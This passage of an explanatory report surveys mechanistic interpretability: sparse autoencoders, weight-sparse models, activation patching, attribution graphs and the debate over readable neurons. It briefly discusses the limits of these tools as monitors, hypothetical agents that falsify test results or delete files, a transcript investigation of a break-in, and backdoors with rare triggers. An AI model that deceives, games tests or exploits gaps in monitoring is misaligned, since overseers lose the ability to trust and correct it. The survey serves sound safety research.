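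Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as badly as the original model does with a dictionary inserted. GPT-4 with their dictionary inserted performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated that this was the best reported result, and that most dictionaries, inserted at one layer, made a model perform like one trained with 1% to 10% of its computation, or less. His estimate was rough because it relied on extrapolated scaling curves and most papers did not report scores that were easy to convert. A full account of the model would require inserting dictionaries at many layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

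Training methods have improved since then. For example, McDougall and colleagues briefly retrained some dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. They report the increase in prediction loss but don't convert it to an equivalent amount of training computation, so it is hard to tell how outdated Bushnaq's estimate is.

Bigger dictionaries would reduce the error only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, and it fitted much better when it included a constant amount of error that remains however many features are added. With 32 active features per token, this constant is about 20% of the variation in the activations, according to the formula. The rest of the error falls so slowly that halving it would take about 70 times as many features. The constant error might be noise, or structure that a sum of a few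 directions cannot express.

How much an incomplete dictionary matters depends on the task. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that slipped into Chinese while answering in English. Ranking the features by strength revealed one for Chinese, and suppressing it fixed the answer. An incomplete dictionary is enough for this kind of fix, as long as it contains the right feature. But a search that finds no sign of deception is only weak evidence that there is none, because it covers only what the dictionary captures.

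### The price of encoding in one step

Some of the error comes from using a fast encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) contrasts this encoder with sparse coding, an older technique that solves a new optimisation problem for every activation to find the best combination of features. An autoencoder instead applies the same learned encoder weights to every activation, which researchers call amortised inference.

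Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.8, 0.6). An activation that contains only B, at strength 1, is (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that scores features by how well their directions match the activation gives B a score of 1 but also gives A a score of 0.8, because the directions overlap. Keeping both would produce the reconstruction (1.6, 0.6), which doubles the first coordinate. Ignoring scores for A below 0.9 would fix this, but then the encoder would miss A when it was present at strength 0.7.

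Training could find encoder weights that cancel the overlap between two features, but no single set of weights can cancel every overlap among a million features represented by 8,192 numbers. Solving for the best combination of features for each token would avoid many of the resulting mistakes. But if the solver had to go through the dictionary 100 times, encoding one token at one layer of the 70-billion-weight model would take as much computation as running the whole model about 12 times.

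Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace several familiar defects to this shortcut, including dead features and features that are active on a large share of all tokens. They also trace splitting, where one concept breaks up into several narrower features, and absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a "city" feature might fail to activate on "Paris" because a "Paris" feature is already active. They found that forcing the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time usually made several of these defects worse.

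Replacing some or all of the one-step encoding with optimisation for each activation made the defects significantly milder. This suggests that some of the errors in current dictionaries come from limited computation. A proposed compromise groups features with similar directions, to get some of the benefit without a full search for each activation. Absorption is a particular problem for anyone relying on labels, because a feature can look clear in the examples where it activates and still fail to activate in others where it should.

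### Models built to be readable

A developer could train a model that is easier to read, rather than decompose a finished one. A second OpenAI team led by Leo Gao tried this in November 2025, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest values in each grid of weights and set the rest to zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

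The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

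The circuits also let researchers predict mistakes. One model decided whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that the two kinds of model work in similar ways.

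Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in those units and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never fully catch up, because even a chip designed for them would need extra space to route each weight individually. The researchers do not expect the method to produce a readable frontier model.

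The largest models that stayed readable had tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of models up to the ability of GPT-3 (2020), in the hope that larger models reuse the same kinds of circuit. At the current overhead, reaching that level would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5 to 50 times the number needed to train the 70-billion-weight model.

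A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at even smaller pieces, the individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the ordinary model it used for comparison. All of these results come from models that nobody would choose to deploy.

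As a step toward interpreting models that people use, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the part of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Bridging a frontier model across everything it can do would take too much computing power, so they suggest covering only a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception.

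## How long does it take to explain a single behaviour?

A dictionary of features lists parts that a model might use, but explaining a behaviour means finding which parts produced it and how they worked together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained researcher using Anthropic's 2025 tools could usually get the overall picture for one short prompt in one to two hours. But the tools gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and each account covered a single token of output.

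### Swapping activations between two prompts

The standard way to find a circuit is activation patching. Researchers choose a behaviour with a clear right answer, write pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant detail, and choose a number to measure the behaviour. They run the model on one prompt, replace the activation of one part of the model with its value from the other prompt, and check how much the number changes. If it changes a lot, that part carries information the behaviour depends on.

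Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The second prompt could be "When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no repeated name. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" therefore measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. Suppose that swaps in an imaginary model give these results:

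| Attention head overwritten | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | |
| A | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| B | 2.6 | −0.9 |
| C | 3.5 | 0 |
| D | 4.0 | +0.5 |

Heads A and B help the model get the answer, D works against it, and C seems irrelevant. If all the other heads look like C, the researchers keep A, B and D and overwrite everything else at once. If the difference is then 3.0, the three heads reproduce 86% of the behaviour, and the heads that looked irrelevant when tested one at a time account for the rest.

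The researchers then look for earlier parts that A and B depend on, and repeat the process until they reach the input. They also have to work out what each part does, for example by checking which words a head attends to.

### Circuits found by hand

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights and 144 attention heads, performs the Mary and John task, known as indirect object identification. Over 100,000 of the task's sentences, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

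The five researchers worked back from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers overwrote all the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

The explanation also predicted that repeating both names would cause mistakes, because the model could no longer find the answer by looking for a repeated name. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%.

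The circuit was still incomplete. When the researchers disabled the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model very differently. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. They skipped some checks for lack of time.

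A year later, seven researchers at Google DeepMind tried the approach on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), they studied how the model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question once it knows the right answer. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this. The one with 7 billion weights scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing.

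Finding the last step of the circuit was fairly easy. Because the final activation is a sum, one run shows how much every part directly contributes to each letter's score. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Overwriting just those 45 with values from a question with a different answer carried over most of the model's performance on that question. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

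Working out how these heads recognise the right letter was much harder. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the heads use an item's position in a list, such as "second item". This explanation still worked when they changed the punctuation, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the mechanism they had isolated explained only a third to a half of the performance. They traced little of the earlier part of the circuit and did not study how the model knows which answer is right. Activation patching works on a large model, but it mostly shows where information flows, and people still have to work out what that information is. The researchers called the work very labour intensive and urged others to automate it.

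### Automating the search

A few months earlier, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the first automated search, a program called ACDC. It starts at the model's output and works back through the connections between the model's parts. It overwrites one connection at a time with its value from the second prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection permanently.

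One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and they involved all five types of component in the known circuit.

ACDC automates only the patching. Someone still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the size of the parts, then explain what the remaining parts do. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as "not robust". It did badly on two artificial models with known circuits until they overwrote connections with zeros instead of values from a second prompt. In one case, the order in which it tested connections changed the result. It may also miss the smallest circuit, as can any search that deletes parts one by one.

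Testing every connection becomes expensive in large models. Chinchilla has about 40 million, counted the same way. Testing each one on 100 prompts of 100 tokens would take around 5.6 × 10²² operations for one behaviour. That would cost about $150,000, assuming the same chip speed and price as in the dictionary estimate. Later methods avoid most of this cost by using gradients to estimate the effects of many small changes at once, but those estimates can be wrong.

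### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a method that traces features instead of whole attention heads and explains one prompt at a time. The first step is to build a replacement model, which uses the features of a cross-layer transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. The replacement is only a rough copy: for a research model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

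For the prompt under study, the researchers add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but the corrections are unexplained.

The next step is to draw the graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. Each connection's strength is its source's activity multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.2 from "Texas", 0.9 from "say a capital" and −0.3 from everything else. Its total input is 1.8, and two-thirds of that comes from "Texas".

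Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes those with little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues compared several settings on one prompt that called for an acronym. They scored each graph for completeness, meaning how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts still in the graph. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand.

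The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step matters, but it doesn't show that the rest of the graph is right.

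Training the transcoder is expensive, but researchers do it only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion weights and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. At $4 an hour, the larger model would cost roughly $15,000. After that, explaining a behaviour mostly takes people's time. An experienced researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, but working out the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and checking it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

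These times apply to cases where the method worked. If failed attempts took just as long, each satisfying explanation would take four to eight hours, though researchers may abandon a hopeless graph quickly. Even eight hours is far less than the earlier studies required. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available to outside researchers for popular models with public weights.

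### What the graphs leave out

The biggest gap in the original graphs is attention. They take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features active on the letter B, but not how it had picked the right option. The 2023 Chinchilla study had partly explained this step in terms of attention heads.

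Anthropic's researchers also found the graphs nearly useless for some simple cases of repeated text, which older methods could explain. In July 2025 they published a method in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* for adding attention to the graphs by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. This is difficult because attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of two tokens. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token, which gives about 55,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens.

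Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behaviour. The researchers gave the model a request, with scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also normally include only active features, while the explanation may lie in a feature that something else has switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and which familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why those features are inactive. The team found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method works only if the researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

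### Attempts to reduce the work

Skipping the transcoder is one way to save money. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper involving the AI research lab Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small sets of neurons that represented the state, and changing those neurons could change the model's answer.

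Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on their measures, so a transcoder may still be worth training. But a researcher who wants to investigate a new model quickly may prefer neurons, which can be used immediately. With either method, someone still has to work out what the neurons or features mean.

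Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) reduce the computing by finding the signals passing between attention heads from a single run of the model, with no replacement model and no patching. They also found that circuits differ from prompt to prompt within the same task. The older studies averaged over many prompts, which can hide these differences. A researcher who spends a few hours on one prompt may therefore explain only that prompt and not the behaviour in general.

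Having AI agents read the graphs could save far more human time. In July 2025, Anthropic described agents that use interpretability tools in audits, but published measurements of the hours agents save on circuit tracing are hard to find. It is also hard to test whether agents can find circuits, because they may have memorised the famous ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 described the Mary and John circuit from memory, including the numbers of individual heads, but credited the discovery to the wrong organisation.

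### From one token to a transcript

An attribution graph explains one token, while an AI agent may write tens of thousands in a single task. As an illustration, suppose an agent has written 50,000 tokens, each graph takes 1.5 hours, and one graph in four gives a satisfying account:

| Tokens explained | Human time | Satisfying accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 75,000 hours (about 40 working years) | 12,500 |
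| One in every 100 | 750 hours (about five months) | 125 |
| Ten chosen by the investigator | 15 hours | 2 or 3 |

Nobody would explain every token, since many only complete a word or a standard phrase, and neighbouring tokens often share a mechanism. But the estimate is otherwise optimistic, because its time and success rate come from short prompts. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts. Even one graph per transcript would have taken about 1,950 hours.

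Longer text also makes each graph bigger. A full graph requires roughly one backward pass through the model for every active feature, and each pass takes longer when there is more text. Going from 30 tokens to 50,000 multiplies both the number of passes and the computation in each by about 1,700, so the full graph would take nearly 3 million times as much. Ameisen and colleagues have a version for longer prompts that follows only the most influential nodes, which avoids most of this computation but may miss causes that are spread thinly over the text.

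Behaviour that follows written reasoning is harder to explain. Suppose a model reasons for 5,000 tokens, writes "so I should delete the file", and then issues the command. A graph for the command will probably trace it to that sentence, which is correct but adds nothing to what the investigator already knew. The investigator then has to explain the sentence, which depends on earlier sentences, and so on. If the investigator has a one-in-four chance of explaining each link satisfactorily, and the chances are independent, they will explain a chain of three links once in 64 attempts on average. These links also rely heavily on attention to text far back in the transcript, which the graphs explain least well.

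The experiment is also harder to set up. In the Mary and John task, researchers can write a matching prompt and compare two possible next tokens. A decision to falsify a test result may not happen at a single token, and there may be no obvious matching transcript in which the agent behaves honestly. The investigator has to guess when the agent made the decision before choosing what to measure.

When an agent uses tools, part of the process happens outside the model. If the agent searches the web, runs a program and reads the result, a graph of its activations cannot explain why the program returned that result. Patching is also harder, because a change that makes the agent issue a different command will also change the reply, so the researcher has to run the new command in a copy of the original environment. There may be no such copy if the agent was using a live website or working with other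 agents.

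## Can a frontier model be explained completely?

Nobody has explained a frontier model completely, and researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation that a person could use exists. The field's most widely quoted goal is more modest. In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic, the company he runs, was aiming to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

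Amodei compared this to a brain scan that would probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or to seek power. A scan can show a tumour without explaining how the brain works, so Anthropic could reach this goal while understanding only part of the model. But "most model problems" includes problems nobody has thought to look for, and finding those requires broad coverage of the model's concepts. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, about 30 times the number of features in Anthropic's largest published dictionary. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the tools behind Anthropic's newer monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

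Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks complete explanation is the wrong goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems don't generally reduce to mechanisms a person can read. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of brain cells. Hendrycks and Hiscott also share Lillicrap and Kording's worry that an explanation short enough to hold in mind would leave out nearly all of a terabyte-sized model, including the millions of weak associations and exceptions on which its ability may depend. They would rather start from patterns across whole activations and work down.

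The comparison with weather only partly supports them. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they do calculate the weather by applying physical laws to blocks of air several kilometres across. This works because the laws stay fairly simple at that scale. Nobody knows whether neural networks have a similarly convenient level of description. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University discusses the view that a network's quality and its interpretability inevitably conflict. Potts thinks it wiser to judge interpretability claim by claim than to dismiss the whole area.

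### A second look at single neurons

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that the convenient level is the single neuron. Cammarata helped pioneer the study of neurons at OpenAI, was pessimistic for years about understanding networks in detail, and now works at the AI startup Goodfire. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, but an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it, according to Landymore (2026) in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. OpenAI had also been talking to Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, so Goodfire had a commercial interest in the essay's reception.

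Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an *MIT Technology Review* article about the debate. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, and researchers had described it in the wrong terms.

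Cammarata also withdraws evidence that he helped to produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now says that no later neurons read the combination. He knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

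He then trained improved versions of the network, with ordinary changes to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved versions. He also varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Smaller versions used broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

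Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and grows related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated patterns. The two theories make different predictions:

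| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Why two things share a neuron | They rarely occur together, so they seldom interfere | One use grew out of the other |
| What happens in a smaller network | More unrelated things share neurons | Neurons cover broader concepts |
| What a researcher should do first | Train a second network, such as an SAE, to separate the concepts | Study the neurons directly |

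For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion weights. Its neurons can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately because the two can do different jobs. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In smaller samples, looking only at strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures.

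These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher could call that one broad job or several narrow ones, and including weaker activations makes more neurons look mixed. Some of the apparent mixing came from the tool, which analysed only earlier text and so missed that many of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata says the overall figure is a rough indication, and that he kept it because early readers wanted a number.

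In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older GPT-2 and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new audit examined a different model with better tools and different criteria, and it counted poles instead of neurons. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore can't be attributed to any one cause, and some of it may come from the change in criteria.

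### How much of superposition survives

Researchers have produced superposition on purpose in toy networks trained on artificial data, so the mechanism is real. They disagree about how much large trained models use it, and counting polysemantic neurons does not settle that. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "dog" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both concepts, so it looks polysemantic. But the layer has as many neurons as concepts, and the two directions are perpendicular, so nothing is in superposition.

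Superposition can exist even when every neuron has a clear function. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, 25,600 in each of its 64 layers. They all add their outputs to activations that contain only 5,120 numbers. At most 5,120 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that space, so the neurons' output directions must overlap. The overlap may do little harm if few neurons are strongly active at once, but researchers who read the activations between layers still have to account for it. Cammarata's evidence is much weaker against superposition in those activations than against superposition among neurons.

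In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's answer as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, but in both cases it raises the probability of "John". An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

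In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. These results independently support Cammarata's view that neurons are easier to read than researchers had thought. But a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even a simple fact rarely has a single readable location.

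### How Goodfire tested its descriptions

The technical companion to Cammarata's essay followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons combine two weighted sums of the activation *x*:

neuron's activation = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *g* and *u* are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The first sum acts as a gate, and the second mostly determines the sign of the neuron's activation. If the sums are 3 and −2, the activation is about −5.7. If they are −3 and −2, the activation is only about 0.3, because the gate is nearly closed. The model multiplies the result by a fixed direction and adds it to the activation that passes to the next layer.

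Tigges and colleagues first checked how many neurons matter at a time. The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many small MLPs and selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They did not zero any neurons in a shared expert that runs on every token.

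A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. In the earlier example, where lowering the loss from 2.25 to 2.0 took ten times as much training computation, a rise of this size would cancel the benefit of a little over 40% of the computation. An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues use a separate step to restore the model's reasoning after pruning, bringing back what they call "double-negative" activations.

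The researchers then worked out what the strong activations do. For each one, they traced a "subcircuit", meaning the earlier neurons that caused it and the later neurons that used the result. They grouped subcircuits that perform similar functions into "modes". Because modes are based on the part the neuron plays, two very different texts can belong to the same mode, and the same word can fall into two modes if the model uses it differently. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had several, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare "tornado" mode.

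Grouping of this kind can produce tidy clusters from almost anything, so Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, which mix many neurons together. If random directions had equally few and clear modes, the tidiness would come from the method rather than from anything special about neurons.

AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers scored in several ways:

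| Test | What a model given only the description must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predict whether the neuron activates in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

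The detection score is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron activates and when it doesn't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag about 50,000, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. The test is also easier when the comparison passages are random. A vague description such as "places in the American West" would distinguish passages about Colorado from most random passages, but not from passages about Utah.

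Simulation is a harder test because it measures how well the description can replace the neuron. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that. A score of 73% means the actual simulation undoes about 0.006. That is a good result for a few sentences of text, but it applies only to strong activations and to the effect of a single neuron. The synthesis result shows that the agents found something that drives the neuron, but they may have missed other things that do.

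### What larger models and unusual text might change

All the pruning results in the companion paper came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, or about 290,000 compared with about 14,000 based on the models' published dimensions.

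The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many weights as the smallest, so the number of neurons to explain grew more slowly than the model. Even so, 290,000 neurons are far too many for a person to read for one token. If the trend continued, a model another hundred times larger would need several million per token. Cammarata reports similarly readable neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, but an explanation that has to include millions of neurons is still long even if each one is readable.

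*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions whether the results would hold for unusual text. It points out that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, which ordinary documents may not reveal. The post suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, developers' system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should have to predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

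This objection is important because a neuron's description depends on the examples someone collected. If a neuron has a second mode that appears once in 100 billion tokens, a sample of 10 billion will probably miss it. Such a rare mode hardly matters for most purposes, but it is the kind of exception a developer looks for when checking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

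Other researchers doubted that the essay changed much. *MIT Technology Review* reported that Potts considered it little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, according to *Media Monitor*. These reactions came before the companion paper, which supplies much of the missing evidence about neurons but does less to answer Potts's objection that the underlying problems are no easier. Transluce researchers have reported that neuron descriptions did not explain complex behaviour, although the lab was also involved in work that traced circuits through neurons.

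Cammarata accepts some of this. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Why naming the parts is not enough

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, *Media Monitor* relates. He also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata estimates the share of neuron poles that have one main job a person can recognise, while Hilton estimates how much of what the model does anyone can explain. There is no agreed unit for that, so Hilton's figure is best read as an expert's judgement. It fits his organisation's experience, since the largest trained network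 it believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose a model that assesses loans has three neurons, correctly named "has debts", "is under 25" and "high risk". The first two are either 0 or 1, and the third activates when their sum exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, the model treats young applicants as high risk only when they have debts. If it is 0.5, the model treats all young applicants as high risk. The neurons have the same names in both models, but the second model discriminates by age much more than the first. To tell the models apart, someone has to examine how the neurons combine.

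A real model has far more combinations of neurons than individual neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, but they form about 1.3 trillion pairs in which one neuron could influence another in a later layer. Most of these influences are probably tiny, and pruning helps by removing most neurons for any one token, but the important neurons change from token to token. These neurons are also all in the MLPs, so describing them does not explain what the model's 4,096 attention heads do.

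Small errors also add up. Suppose each description lets someone predict its neuron correctly 95% of the time, and a decision depends on 50 neurons. If the errors are independent, all 50 predictions will be right only about 8% of the time. Some mistakes would not affect the decision, so a person might still predict the decision correctly more often than that. But a complete explanation would have to work for decisions that depend on thousands of neurons.

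A direct test of completeness would replace every neuron with a simulation based on its description and measure how well the rebuilt model works. This would be very expensive, because Goodfire's model still uses 12,800 neurons per token (320 in each of 40 layers), plus those in its shared experts. A 1,000-token text would need at least 12.8 million simulated activations. Until someone runs this test, even on a smaller model, the high scores for individual neurons cannot show how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions explain together.

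If 2–4% of Qwen3-32B's neuron poles are not understood, that leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained. Nobody knows whether these are mostly noise or handle the unusual computations that an auditor would most want to see.

Descriptions of neurons can be useful even when they fall far short of explaining a whole model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They take little extra work to try, because the developer already has them.

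### Why two leading teams changed course

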